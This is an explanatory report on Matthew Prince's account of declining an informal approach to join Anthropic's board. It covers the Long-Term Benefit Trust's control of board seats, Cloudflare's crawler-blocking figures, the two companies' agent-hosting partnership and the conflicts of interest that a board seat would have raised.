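# Matthew Prince's account of declining an approach to join Anthropic's board

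## What Prince said in May 2026

In May 2026 Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, wrote on X that the AI company Anthropic had informally approached him about joining its board and that he had declined. He added that he had sent a copy of Aristotle's *Politics*, a treatise on how communities should govern themselves, to Dario and Daniela Amodei, the siblings who lead Anthropic.

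The exact wording of the post, its date in May and the X conversation it belonged to remain unconfirmed. Prince is not known to have named the person who approached him, dated the approach or given a reason for refusing, and no public reply from Anthropic or either of the Amodeis has been found. It is unclear whether he sent the book with his refusal or at another time, and he is not known to have offered it as an explanation. He had brought Aristotle into discussions of his work before, including in an interview with the journalist Nilay Patel, published as Patel's *Why Cloudflare CEO Matthew Prince is the internet's unlikely defender*.

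Prince has first-hand knowledge of most of this, including whether he declined and whether he sent a book. His account is weaker evidence of what Anthropic had in mind, because two people can leave an informal conversation with different ideas of how serious it was. Prince may have thought he was being considered as a candidate when Anthropic was only asking a well-connected executive a hypothetical question. Without Anthropic's version, the safest description is Prince's own, an informal approach.

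### The people and the companies

Prince started Cloudflare at Harvard Business School in 2009, according to the introduction to Stratechery's *An Interview with Cloudflare Founder and CEO Matthew Prince*. The company runs a large network between websites and their visitors that delivers pages faster and blocks attacks. It offers a basic service for free and charges for additional services. Prince was still chief executive in December 2026, when Nolan (2026) interviewed him for *'This isn't over'* about the threat AI poses to the encryption that protects the internet.

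He is also co-chair of Cloudflare's board, as well as the company's co-founder and chief executive (Cloudflare, 2025). In the same notice, he welcomes three new directors: a former president of the New York Stock Exchange, a former chief technology officer of Cloudflare and a Harvard professor. Anthropic had therefore approached someone with long experience of boards, though as a founder running his own company.

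Anthropic develops the Claude family of AI models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, left OpenAI with a group of other employees to create Anthropic (Albergotti, *Anthropic's Amodei grows up on the job*, 2026). Daniela Amodei, a co-founder and the company's president, has spoken for it when it named new directors, for example in a statement quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump's first term* (2026).

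On May 19, 2026, the same month as Prince's post, Cloudflare (2026) announced a partnership with Anthropic to run AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user) on Cloudflare's network. Prince praised the partnership in the announcement. Nothing found so far connects the partnership with the approach about the board, and without the post's exact date, it is unclear whether the post or the announcement came first.

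### What a director of Anthropic does

A company's directors make up its board, which appoints and can remove the chief executive and approves major decisions such as issuing shares or selling the business. Directors do not run the company day to day unless they also hold a job there, as both Amodeis do. Under the law of Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, directors owe the company the same duties of care and loyalty no matter who put them on the board.

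Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Delaware law requires its directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the company's stated public purpose, which is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly so that humanity benefits in the long run. The law gives directors wide discretion over how to strike that balance, so the choice of directors matters. Two boards could read the same purpose and reach different decisions about, for example, how quickly to release a product.

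The Long-Term Benefit Trust (the Trust), whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic, makes much of that choice because it elects some of the company's directors. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, describes the Trust as controlling the board. It does so through these elections, and its trustees do not automatically become directors. By the time of Prince's post, directors it had chosen already made up most of the board, according to an Anthropic announcement of April 14, 2026, quoted by Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor who has followed the Trust's progress.

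### From an approach to an election

An informal approach is a conversation about whether someone would consider a board seat, before any nomination or vote. It might come from the chief executive, a sitting director, a large investor or a recruitment firm. The person asking usually wants to learn whether the candidate has the time and interest, and whether an obvious conflict rules them out. Neither side has committed to anything, and the people who can fill the seat may not yet know about the conversation.

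If the candidate is willing, the company looks more closely at their record, other posts and shareholdings. The candidate meets more of the directors and asks about the workload, the pay and the company's legal risks. The company then makes an offer in the ordinary sense, telling the candidate that it wants them and asking for a definite answer. This offer is often conditional, because the person making it may not have the power to fill the seat alone.

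Nomination means formally putting a name forward. At a company listed on a US stock exchange, a board committee commonly recommends candidates, the full board adopts the list, and shareholders vote on it at the annual meeting, usually with no more candidates than seats. When a seat falls vacant between meetings, the remaining directors can often fill it themselves. A candidate becomes a director only once whoever has the power to fill the seat has chosen them and they have agreed to serve.

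At Anthropic, the power to elect directors is divided. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post by the pseudonymous loops (2026), describes the arrangement as it stood that October: the Trust elected four of the seven directors, holders of common stock elected two, and holders of voting preferred stock, the class that outside investors typically buy, elected one. An executive who approached a candidate for one of the Trust's seats could recommend that person to the trustees, who might well listen, but could not promise the seat. It is not publicly known whether Anthropic had a particular seat in mind for Prince, or which one, so it is also unclear whose vote he would have needed.

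By his own account, Prince stopped the process at its first stage. No evidence has emerged that anyone nominated him, that the Trust considered him or that a vote was planned, so it would be an overstatement to write that he "turned down a seat on Anthropic's board", which suggests the seat was his if he wanted it. The approach was informal but not trivial. Most board appointments begin with a conversation of this kind, and a candidate who declines at that point is never put to a vote.

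### Why such approaches seldom become public

When companies announce new directors, they have no reason to mention the people who declined to join. Anthropic's notice about Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, who joined its board in 2025, included his reasons for joining and Daniela Amodei's explanation of why the company wanted him. Cloudflare's notice about its own three directors took much the same form.

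There is no regulatory filing against which to check Prince's post. A company listed in the United States must generally report a new director to the securities regulator within days, but it has no general duty to report a conversation with someone who never became one. Anthropic was still a private company in May 2026, so it did not have to report even new directors. An approach that was politely declined may therefore be recorded only in a few people's emails.

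Both sides also have practical reasons to keep quiet. If a refusal becomes known, whoever takes the seat can look like a second choice, and outsiders may ask what put the first candidate off. The candidate may not want their shareholders, employees or customers to wonder whether they were considering other work. If the candidate runs a company that does business with the one asking, people would immediately question whether their loyalties were divided. Discretion also lets both sides speak frankly in the first conversation, because a refusal does little harm to either.

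When refusals do become public, it is often through the press. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board had dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, it approached Dario Amodei about taking over the job and about merging OpenAI with Anthropic. He declined both proposals, which were far more serious than an informal question about a board seat, and the news came out through reporters' sources. Prince, by contrast, disclosed his refusal under his own name, while Anthropic was a business partner of his company.

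## How Anthropic filled its board seats up to May 2026

In the spring of 2026, the Trust controlled more of Anthropic's seven board seats than any other group of voters, and its share had been growing for two years.

### Who elects each seat

Stockholders fill three of the seats. Two belong to common stock, the ordinary shares that founders and employees usually own, and one belongs to preferred stockholders. loops matches the common stock seats to Dario and Daniela Amodei and the preferred seat to Yasmin Razavi of the investment firm Spark Capital. That list dates from October 2026, a few weeks after Anthropic amended its charter, the document that sets out the rights of each class of share, so the seats may have been divided differently in May.

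The Trust elects the other four directors, and the other stockholders do not have to confirm its choices. The Trust can also remove the directors it elects, so they answer to the trustees for as long as they serve.

Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees after a year-long search. According to *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic's 2023 explanation, trustees serve one-year terms and vote on their own successors. Stockholders therefore have no regular vote on the choice of trustees. Through the board, management had a large say in choosing the original group, and a less visible say afterwards.

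### The Class T shares and the timetable

The Trust's power comes from its Class T shares. Anthropic created them in 2023 by amending its charter at the close of its Series C, a round of fundraising from private investors. At the same time it added a board seat for Series C and later investors to fill, so that they would be directly represented. The Class T shares pay nothing and carry no vote on ordinary stockholder business. The Trust held 1,000 of them until September 2026, when Anthropic merged them into a single share, but the number hardly matters because the Trust owns the whole class.

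The shares let the Trust elect a gradually increasing number of directors, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Anthropic tied the increases to dates and to the amount of money it raised, and promised that the Trust would elect a majority within four years regardless. Anthropic said it was going slowly because it wanted a chance to correct an experimental design and thought that a young company works better with fewer parties involved in its decisions.

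The charter sets out the exact milestones. A writer for the blog AI Lab Watch obtained a copy from the State of Delaware in 2024 and discussed it in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. The board then had five seats, of which the Trust would eventually elect three. The last step was due on May 24, 2027, or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. The date of any such determination is not public, so the amount raised doesn't establish when the eight months began. One reader nevertheless commented that the Trust probably had its three seats already, because Anthropic had raised $13.7 billion by November 2024.

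Besides electing directors, the Trust has a right to advance notice of certain major actions. Under the 2024 charter, Anthropic had to give it five days' notice before a sale or transfer of stock carrying half or more of the votes. According to loops, the 2026 charter also requires notice before Anthropic transfers a sufficiently capable AI model. Theo Francis writes in Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, that the Trust can block important decisions, but Anthropic mentions only notice in its own 2023 explanation. In loops's interpretation, the notice is meant to let the Trust act through its directors, who could then vote against the plan.

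### Management's part in finding candidates

Anthropic has not published an account of how it finds board candidates, the step that matters most for Prince's story. In its announcements, it states who appointed a director and usually quotes Daniela Amodei on why the company wanted that person. Her statements show that management welcomed the appointments, but they don't show who first proposed the candidates.

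The best evidence on whether management helped find directors comes from five months after Prince's post. A Reuters report, carried by KSL as *Who controls powerful AI?*, found that Anthropic was putting Daniela Amodei on the board's nominating and corporate governance committee. Nasdaq-listed companies normally need independent directors for that work, but Anthropic qualified for an exemption because the Trust controls most of the board. Her place on the committee makes it plausible, but doesn't establish, that management was also helping to find directors in May.

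The 2026 charter refers to a voting agreement that Anthropic had not published by early October. The Trust appears to be a party to it, and loops raises the possibility that it obliges the Trust to appoint directors in certain ways. If it does, management or investors could have had a formal role in choosing Trust-appointed directors as well as an informal one.

### The four appointments

Jay Kreps, co-founder and chief executive of Confluent, whose software moves data between computer systems in real time, joined the board in May 2024. Anthropic said the Trust had appointed him. Anthropic wanted his experience of building technology businesses and selling to large customers. In the same announcement, it said Luke Muehlhauser was stepping down to concentrate on his job at Open Philanthropy, which funds AI safety research among other causes. The board now had four members: Kreps, Razavi and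 the two Amodeis.

A year later, in May 2025, the Trust appointed Reed Hastings, the co-founder and chairman of Netflix, who had been its chief executive for more than 25 years. He had also served on the boards of Facebook, Microsoft and Bloomberg. Anthropic highlighted his philanthropy, including a recent $50 million gift to Bowdoin College for research on AI and humanity. Neil Buddy Shah, the chair of the Trust, said it chose Hastings for his leadership experience and his interest in AI's effects on society.

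Chris Liddell joined the board in February 2026. He had been chief financial officer of Microsoft, General Motors and International Paper, and deputy White House chief of staff in Donald Trump's first term. Unlike in its other three announcements, Anthropic did not say who had elected him. It said only that stockholders and the Trust both elect directors, and it quoted Daniela Amodei and Liddell but nobody from the Trust.

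On April 14, 2026, the Trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, a physician and the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Daniela Amodei said he had overseen the development and approval of more than 35 new medicines, and compared that work with Anthropic's task of releasing a powerful technology safely. Anthropic announced at the same time that Trust-appointed directors now made up a majority of the board.

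Kreps and Narasimhan were both running other companies when they joined. An approach to a serving chief executive such as Prince was therefore consistent with how Anthropic had been filling its board.

| Date | Change | Who elected the new director | Directors in office | Announced as Trust appointees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Kreps joins, Muehlhauser leaves | The Trust | 4 | 1 |
| May 2025 | Hastings joins | The Trust | 5 | 2 |
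| February 2026 | Liddell joins | Not stated | 6 | 2 |
| April 14, 2026 | Narasimhan joins | The Trust | 7 | 3 |
| May 22, 2026 | Kreps leaves | – | 6 | 2 |

### The missing fourth director

A majority of seven is four, and Anthropic had named only Kreps, Hastings and Narasimhan as the Trust's choices, so at least one of the other four directors must also have counted toward the majority. Anthropic's wording suggests that exactly one did. If two had, the Trust would already have had four of the six directors before Narasimhan arrived, and his appointment would not have produced the majority.

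Liddell is one candidate. loops assigns him to one of the Trust's seats by elimination, on the grounds that the Amodeis hold the common stockholders' two seats and Razavi holds the investors' seat. The argument's weakness is that it relies on the October allocation and assumes that both Amodeis hold common seats.

The other candidate is Daniela Amodei. Kingston first took the April announcement to mean that the Trust had appointed Liddell. After a suggestion from Zach Stein-Perlman, who had been following the Trust since its early days, he now thinks it more likely that Anthropic was counting Daniela Amodei. He doesn't explain why, but a possible reason is in the older charter, which reserved three of five seats for the Trust. In May 2025 the five directors were Kreps, Hastings, Razavi and the two Amodeis. If the Trust had its full three seats then, Razavi or one of the Amodeis must have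 held one of them.

This reading also has a problem. If Daniela Amodei had counted as Trust-appointed in May 2025, the Trust would have had a board majority from then until Liddell joined. The April 2026 statement would then have been about regaining a majority, which Anthropic did not mention. The company could have moved her to a different seat in the meantime, so this isn't decisive, but Liddell is the simpler answer.

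Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public, confirms the general rule. On its cover page, the company states that the directors the Trust elects will be a majority of the board's "authorized members". The same page identifies Dario Amodei as a director and Daniela Amodei as the board's chairperson, without indicating who elected either of them, and it does not mention Liddell. It therefore doesn't show which of the two was the fourth Trust-appointed director in April. The filing is also dated October 26, six months after the April announcement.

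### Kreps's departure and the date of Prince's post

According to Kingston, Kreps announced on LinkedIn on May 22, 2026 that he had stepped down. The date fits with *Anthropic*, Palazzolo's organisation chart for the technology publication The Information, which still listed him as a director when she last updated it on May 18. loops presumes that he left because of a conflict of interest but gives no evidence.

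His departure left six directors. Kingston counts three from the Trust and three from the stockholders, and that split holds whether the Trust's fourth director in April was Liddell or Daniela Amodei. If it was Liddell, the Trust's remaining directors were Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan, and the stockholders' were Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Razavi. If it was Daniela Amodei, she and Liddell swap places.

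The majority that Anthropic announced in April lasted a little over five weeks among serving directors. The Trust still had the right to elect four of seven directors. The S-1 uses the word "authorized", so a vacant seat still counts towards the total. The trustees could have restored their majority by electing someone, but the seat was still empty in early October.

An even split gives the chief executive an advantage because, under the charter as it stood in October, he breaks ties on the board if he is a director and has no conflict of interest in the vote. If the same rule applied in May, Dario Amodei would have had the deciding vote in any vote that divided the directors evenly according to who elected them. There is no evidence of such a vote, and Trust-appointed directors may well disagree with one another.

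Only the month of Prince's post is known, so it could have come before or after Kreps's exit. If he posted before May 22, the board had seven serving directors and no announced vacancy. If he posted in the last days of the month, the board had an empty seat by then, but Anthropic must have approached him earlier, perhaps by weeks or months, and so possibly while Kreps was still a director.

Anthropic also didn't need a vacancy to talk to candidates. The board grew from four members to seven in under two years, and companies often approach candidates long before a seat is available. No source connects Prince with Kreps's seat, and the evidence supports only that the two events happened in the same month.

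### Can stockholders overrule the Trust?

The most persistent criticism of the Trust is that the stockholders it is supposed to balance can take its power away. Anthropic explained in 2023 that most changes to the arrangement would need the agreement of the trustees and of either the board or the other stockholders. However, the company also included what it called "failsafe" provisions, which allow a large enough supermajority of stockholders to change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority rises as the Trust gains seats.

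AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* based its case against the Trust on these provisions. Stockholders could apparently overrule, alter or abolish the Trust, and Anthropic had not published the size of the supermajority required. The post concluded that Anthropic had not shown publicly that the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked. That claim is narrower than the title suggests, because the Trust could have had real power under documents that nobody outside Anthropic had read.

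The same blog's later post on the charter, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, answered some of the concern. In 2024, changing the charter's terms on the Trust required a special stockholder vote and the approval of at least 75% of the board, which meant four of five directors. Once the Trust had elected three of the five, any two of them could have blocked an amendment. A board of seven under the same rule would need six votes, so two opponents would again be enough. The post acknowledged that this gave the Trust a good deal of protection, but only against changes to the charter.

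A separate trust agreement, which was not public, governs the Trust itself. Anthropic had disclosed that the company, and stockholders who had owned a large enough stake for long enough, could go to court to enforce the agreement. AI Lab Watch's writer first suspected that this gave investors a way to control the trustees. An outside adviser then told the writer that such clauses are normal in Delaware and matter only if a trust breaks its own rules. The writer found this reassuring but had not checked it.

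By October 2026 the argument was only about the trust agreement. loops found nothing in the amended charter that would let other stockholders override the Trust. The charter allows the Class T shares to be converted into ordinary ones, but only with the Trust's consent. Any power to dissolve the Trust without its consent must therefore be in the trust agreement, whose terms were still undisclosed when Bilanz published its article later that month.

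A supermajority also depends on which stockholders can vote. According to Anthropic's S-1, its non-voting shares, called Class N, belong primarily to "strategic business partners", who get the same economic rights as other investors. If the technology companies that had invested in Anthropic could vote their shares, a few commercial partners might have been able to decide the outcome. However, Class N shares generally become voting shares when a partner sells them to an unaffiliated buyer.

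The older rules seem to have worked similarly. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a machine-compiled reference page, gives the threshold before November 2025 as 75% of the voting power, excluding non-voting preferred stock and the Trust's own shares. It also mentions an alternative route through majorities of the founders' stock and the preferred stock. The page marks this entry as only partly confirmed, so the figures are tentative. If they are right, large investors without votes could not have taken part in the 75% vote, and the founders, employees and financial investors with votes had the power to rewrite the Trust's rules.

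Excluding the business partners answers only part of the criticism, because it makes it harder for a large customer or supplier to remove the Trust for commercial reasons but leaves the decision to a smaller group in which the founders have more weight. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the filing that the founders and employees together could overrule the Trust once the founders' new voting rights took effect with the share sale.

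Some scholars see the stockholders' power as a strength. In *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, Gioino (2026) interviewed Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor who wrote a paper with doctoral candidate Idan Reiter on companies that give outsiders power over investors for the sake of a mission. Fried and Reiter describe Anthropic's version as the better model because a supermajority of investors can end the Trust and remove its directors. Fried expects the trustees to push the company in their preferred direction and to back off when investors object strongly enough.

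His cautionary example is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed to independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the directors announced that they would not renew the licence of the company's Israeli partner. Unilever then faced boycotts and lawsuits, and state pension funds sold its stock. It responded by giving the partner permanent rights to sell in Israel and Israeli-controlled territories, the opposite of what the directors had wanted, and later spun off its ice cream business. Fried and Reiter conclude that guardians who are hard to remove may damage both the investors and the mission.

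Fried and AI Lab Watch broadly agree on how the mechanism works but disagree about whether it is desirable. Someone who wants the Trust to stop a dangerous product when nearly all the investors favour releasing it will find the failsafe alarming. Fried thinks a trust that could do that would probably provoke a fight and lose it. The failsafe matters much less in an ordinary disagreement, because using it requires a large supermajority, which divided investors could not assemble.

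According to loops, earlier versions of the charter required certain matters listed in an unpublished agreement to be approved by either 61% of the directors or the director whom the preferred stockholders elected. A Trust majority of three directors out of five (60%) or four out of seven (57%) would therefore have needed one more director to agree.

Fried acknowledges that Anthropic's arrangement has not been tested. There is no public record up to May 2026 of the Trust removing a director, or of stockholders trying to overrule it. The Trust had visibly used its power only to make appointments, and critics had doubts about those too.

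### Few specialists in AI safety

The first five trustees included two people with a strong background in AI safety, the study of how to prevent serious harm from AI. Paul Christiano had founded the Alignment Research Center, which works on making AI systems act as their developers intend, and Jason Matheny led the RAND Corporation, which researches and advises on security policy. Matheny left in December 2023 and Christiano in April 2024. In a comment that Kingston quotes, Stein-Perlman called it concerning that the Trust might lose both without replacing them with other specialists, while appointing people from outside the field to the board.

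By May 2026 the Trust had three trustees. Shah ran the Clinton Health Access Initiative, Richard Fontaine ran the Center for a New American Security, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar was a former justice of the California Supreme Court. According to Anthropic, Shah said when Cuéllar joined that January that the Trust needed leaders who understood how AI was changing the balance of power between countries. Kingston, looking at a slightly different group of trustees later in the year, thought they covered foreign policy and economic disruption well, but were weaker on the risk of people losing control of AI systems.

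Similarly, none of the directors Kreps, Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan had made a career in AI safety. Kreps's background was in data systems, Hastings's in entertainment and education, Liddell's in finance and government, and Narasimhan's in medicine. But Dario Amodei, who had a seat throughout, is an AI researcher. Mowshowitz wrote in October that the Trust still looked like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

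Anthropic and the Trust have defended the appointments on other grounds. Shah said in April that Narasimhan had spent his career "stewarding breakthrough science responsibly", and a drug company's chief executive has long practice in deciding whether evidence of safety is good enough to release a product. KSL reported that the board later gave him and Liddell the seats on its safety and risk committee. Directors can also ask Anthropic's own researchers for technical advice, but much of it would come from people who work for the management the board is supposed to oversee. A director without a background in the subject would therefore find it harder to tell when to push back.

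## Cloudflare's dealings with Anthropic and the conflicts a board seat could raise

By May 2026 Cloudflare had been working with Anthropic for at least a year. Prince had criticised Anthropic's use of other people's websites for nearly as long, and since April the two companies had sold some competing products. As a director of Anthropic, he would have had to consider its interests as well as Cloudflare's in all three matters.

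### Connecting Claude to outside tools

An AI assistant needs a link to a company's software to work with the invoices or bug reports stored there. Anthropic developed an open standard for these links, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). A software company that wants Claude to reach its product runs an MCP server, a program that carries out the assistant's requests in the product. According to Cloudflare's *MCP Demo Day*, users at first had to install these servers on their own computers. On May 1, 2025, Anthropic introduced Integrations, which let Claude connect to a server over the internet, so users only had to enter an address.

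Cloudflare wanted the business of hosting those servers. On the same day, Cloudflare (2025) announced that Asana, Atlassian, PayPal, Stripe and other companies were using Workers, its platform for running developers' code, to connect their products to Claude. Cloudflare supplied the tools for logging users in and for limiting what an assistant could see and do. Mahesh Murag, an Anthropic product manager, said in the announcement that Cloudflare was helping to simplify and secure the connections. In its own announcement, Anthropic named Cloudflare as one of the first ten services Claude could connect to and as a way for developers to build more connections.

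Cloudflare also offers Claude to its own customers. Its developer page *Claude Opus 4.5* has instructions for calling that model through Cloudflare's platform, with prices in the Cloudflare dashboard. Prince has said that all the big AI companies use Cloudflare's services, which would include Anthropic, but no published figure has been found for what either company pays the other.

### The default block on AI crawlers

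A crawler is a program that fetches web pages automatically. Search engines have used crawlers for decades, and most websites welcomed them because search engines sent readers who saw advertisements or bought subscriptions. AI companies use crawlers to collect text for training models and to look things up for users, who often read the answer without visiting the site it came from.

On July 1, 2025, Cloudflare began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers, unless the AI company paid the site. In Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day* (2025), Prince wrote that AI crawlers were stripmining the web and giving almost no traffic in return. He wrote that getting traffic from OpenAI was 750 times more difficult than from "the Google of old", and from Anthropic 30,000 times more difficult.

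The block was narrower than the announcement suggested. That September, Prince told Stratechery that Cloudflare was blocking crawling for training but not for search, so Claude could still look up a page to answer a user's question. He also said he had at first dismissed publishers' complaints as the usual fear of new technology, but changed his mind when he saw Cloudflare's own data.

Prince directed most of his criticism at Google. He argued that websites could not refuse its AI features without risking their place in its search results, and that this gave Google free material that its competitors might have to pay for. In a March 2026 interview published as Masters of Scale's *The internet is breaking. So what's next?*, he said that when people told OpenAI and Anthropic they should pay for content, the companies replied that they would as soon as Google did. He also said he had become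 more convinced that AI companies were trying to do the right thing.

Cloudflare also had money at stake. In Cloudflare's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), Prince told investors that one of the company's six priorities for the year was to bring in the first revenue it could pass on to smaller websites. He thought this would depend on deals with some of the companies that build AI models. Anthropic could therefore become a payer in a market Cloudflare was trying to set up.

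### Prince's figures for Anthropic

Cloudflare measures the exchange with a crawl-to-referral ratio, the number of web pages a company's bots fetch for each visitor the company sends back to the sites. According to Belson and Rhea in *The crawl before the fall… of referrals*, Cloudflare divides the number of pages served to bots carrying a company's name by the number of page requests referred by that company. It identifies the referrals from the "Referer" header, a line in which a browser gives the site the visitor came from.

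Cloudflare reported that for June 19–26, 2025, Anthropic's bots fetched 70,900 pages for every visitor who arrived through a link in Claude. The French AI company Mistral had the lowest ratio of pages fetched to visitors that week, sending ten visitors for every page its bots fetched.

Prince's published figures for Anthropic run from about 6,000 to 65,000. Some are ratios of pages crawled to visitors sent, while others compare Anthropic with Google about ten years earlier, so they need converting before they can be compared. In the interview behind Digiday's *The accidental guardian*, Prince said that Google's crawler used to fetch two pages for each visitor it sent. On that baseline, "30,000 times more difficult" means 60,000 pages per visitor.

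| When Prince gave the figure | His figure for Anthropic | As pages per visitor | Cloudflare's published ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025, describing six months earlier | 6,000 to 1 | 6,000 | 286,930 (January 2025) |
| June 2025 | About 60,000 to 1 | 60,000 | 71,283 (June 2025) |
| July and September 2025 | 30,000 times harder than old Google | 60,000 | 38,066 (July 2025) |
| Autumn 2025 | 40,000 to 1 | 40,000 | About 25,000 to 100,000 (after May 2025) |
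| March 2026 | 65,000 times harder than old Google | 130,000 | 12,526 (March 2026) |

The ratios for January to July 2025 come from Cloudflare's *The crawl-to-click gap* (2025). The range for later in 2025 comes from Search Engine Land's summary of Cloudflare's review of the year. The March 2026 figure comes from TechnologyChecker's *Claude Statistics Q3 2026* (2026), which drew on Cloudflare's public data.

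TechSpot reported that Prince, speaking at an event in Cannes in June 2025, put Anthropic's ratio at about 60,000 to 1 and OpenAI's at 1,500 to 1. The figures in his July post, 30,000 and 750, are exactly half of those. He was describing the same traffic in a different way, so the lower figure for Anthropic did not reflect an improvement.

Prince's figure of 6,000 is much harder to reconcile with Cloudflare's data. He used it to show that the problem had grown about tenfold in six months. But in Cloudflare's monthly figures, published in August, Anthropic's ratio fell by three quarters between January and June 2025. His earlier figure for OpenAI, 250 to 1, was well below the 1,217 to 1 that Cloudflare published for January. He may have been using older or different data, or TechSpot may have misreported him.

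Cloudflare suggested that the improvement came from Claude's web search, which gave users links to sources they could click on. Anthropic had added the feature in March 2025, at first for paying users in the United States, and had extended it to everyone by May.

The March 2026 figure also doesn't match Cloudflare's published data. If Prince was still comparing with two pages per visitor, 65,000 times harder means 130,000 pages per visitor, about ten times Cloudflare's published ratio for that month. Old data could explain this, because Anthropic's ratio was close to 130,000 in April 2025. But it would not explain his claim in the same interview that traffic from OpenAI was 3,500 times harder to get. That implies 7,000 pages per visitor, and OpenAI's ratio peaked at about 3,700 in 2025. He was probably using a different calculation, which he did not explain in the interview.

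Cloudflare's figures for early April 2026 were 8,800 pages per visitor for Anthropic and 993 for OpenAI, according to a Business Insider article that the blog newscontroller (2026) copied. Prince's basic point, that Anthropic took far more pages per visitor than its main competitor, was therefore still correct shortly before his post about the board. The gap closed quickly afterwards. By TechnologyChecker's count, Anthropic's ratio fell from 12,854 in May to 926 in August, and provisionally to 555 in September.

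### What the ratio leaves out

The main weakness is in the count of visitors. Belson and Rhea acknowledge that Claude's app sends no Referer header, so Cloudflare does not count a person who taps a link there as a visitor from Anthropic. They believe other companies' apps work the same way. The ratios may therefore be too high, and Cloudflare does not know by how much. Search Engine Journal treated this as a serious flaw because people increasingly use AI through apps.

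The count of crawled pages may be too high as well. Cloudflare identifies bots by the names they give, and it noted in August 2025 that Anthropic lagged in letting websites verify its crawler. Other people could therefore run bots under Anthropic's name, and Cloudflare's count might attribute their crawling to Anthropic.

A high ratio also doesn't necessarily mean heavy crawling. In July 2025 Anthropic's crawler accounted for 9.9% of the AI and search crawling that Cloudflare tracked, and OpenAI's three bots for 13.5%, yet Anthropic's ratio was about 35 times OpenAI's. The difference came from ChatGPT sending websites far more visitors than Claude did, probably in large part because ChatGPT had far more users.

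The ratio also doesn't measure what crawling costs a website. Dataconomy (2025) cited a Business Insider report from about a year earlier in which a developer said that AI crawling had doubled a client's cloud computing bills. A site with such bills has reason to complain even if the crawler's owner sends it plenty of visitors.

According to Dataconomy, Anthropic said in September 2025 that it could not confirm Cloudflare's figures and that Claude's web search was sending websites a fast-growing amount of traffic. Cloudflare's data supports the claim about growing traffic. Anthropic has not published its own figures, which would be the obvious way to check Cloudflare's.

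### Claude Managed Agents and the joint product

On April 8, 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Managed Agents, a service that runs AI agents for its customers. An agent needs a model to decide what to do next and a safe place to run the code the model writes. Cloudflare had been selling developers a place to run the code, which they could use with any model. Anthropic now offered both together for $0.08 per hour of running time, or about $58 a month for an agent that never stopped, on top of the normal price of using Claude. Asana and Sentry, both included in Cloudflare's May 2025 announcement, were among the first users.

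Cloudflare's shares fell by about 11% the next day. webhosting.today (2026) considered three possible causes: Anthropic's launch, headlines about share sales by Prince, and a fault at Cloudflare's Philadelphia data centre that had disrupted LinkedIn, Zoom and Shopify for nearly two hours. Prince had no control over the timing of the sales, which followed a plan he had adopted in February 2025. Analysts at 24/7 Wall St. and Yahoo Finance blamed Anthropic's launch. They may well have been right, although a single day's share price cannot prove why investors sold.

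Anthropic's Managed Agents competed with Cloudflare to a limited extent. It worked only with Claude, while Cloudflare could run dozens of models, and it did not compete with Cloudflare's main services for websites.

On May 7, a Goldman Sachs analyst asked Prince whether Anthropic's product was an opportunity or a risk. Prince called it "very positive" for Cloudflare's infrastructure because the big AI companies were looking for partners whose networks could run this kind of work. He had an interest in reassuring investors, but a product announcement 12 days later supported his view.

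That was the partnership of May 19, which Cloudflare called Cloudflare Environments for Claude Managed Agents. Anthropic's platform runs the agent's main loop, in which Claude reads the task, chooses a step and examines the result. Cloudflare's network runs the code, connects the agent to the customer's private systems and records what the agent did. Customers can choose a complete virtual computer for complicated jobs or a much lighter environment that starts in milliseconds.

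Cloudflare was now part of the product that had alarmed its investors six weeks earlier. The announcement doesn't suggest that Anthropic had stopped running customers' code on its own machines, so the companies were partners in selling Managed Agents but could still compete to run the code. They also worked together on security that spring. Cloudflare tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview model on more than 50 of its own code repositories, according to The Decoder's *Cloudflare says Anthropic's Mythos Preview finds exploit chains*.

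### Loyalty to two companies

Conflict-of-interest rules would constrain any appointment of Cloudflare's chief executive to Anthropic's board, but Prince has not given them as his reason for declining.

A director's duty of loyalty requires them to put the company's interests ahead of their own and those of any other organisation they serve. The Delaware Supreme Court held in *Weinberger v. UOP* (1983) that men who were directors of both a parent company and the subsidiary it was buying out owed full loyalty to each company. Prince already owed that loyalty to Cloudflare as its chief executive and co-chair.

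The law allows companies that share a director to do business with each other. The director usually discloses the conflict and recuses themselves, leaving the decision to the other directors. A properly recused director doesn't vote, receive the papers on the subject, attend the discussion or lobby colleagues about it afterwards.

Prince would have had to recuse himself from decisions about the terms of the May 19 partnership. He would probably also have had to recuse himself from decisions about paying websites for crawling, since Cloudflare hoped to be involved in those payments, and about building more of Anthropic's own infrastructure for agents. He might also have had to stay out of discussions about how to respond to the crawling figures, because Cloudflare published them.

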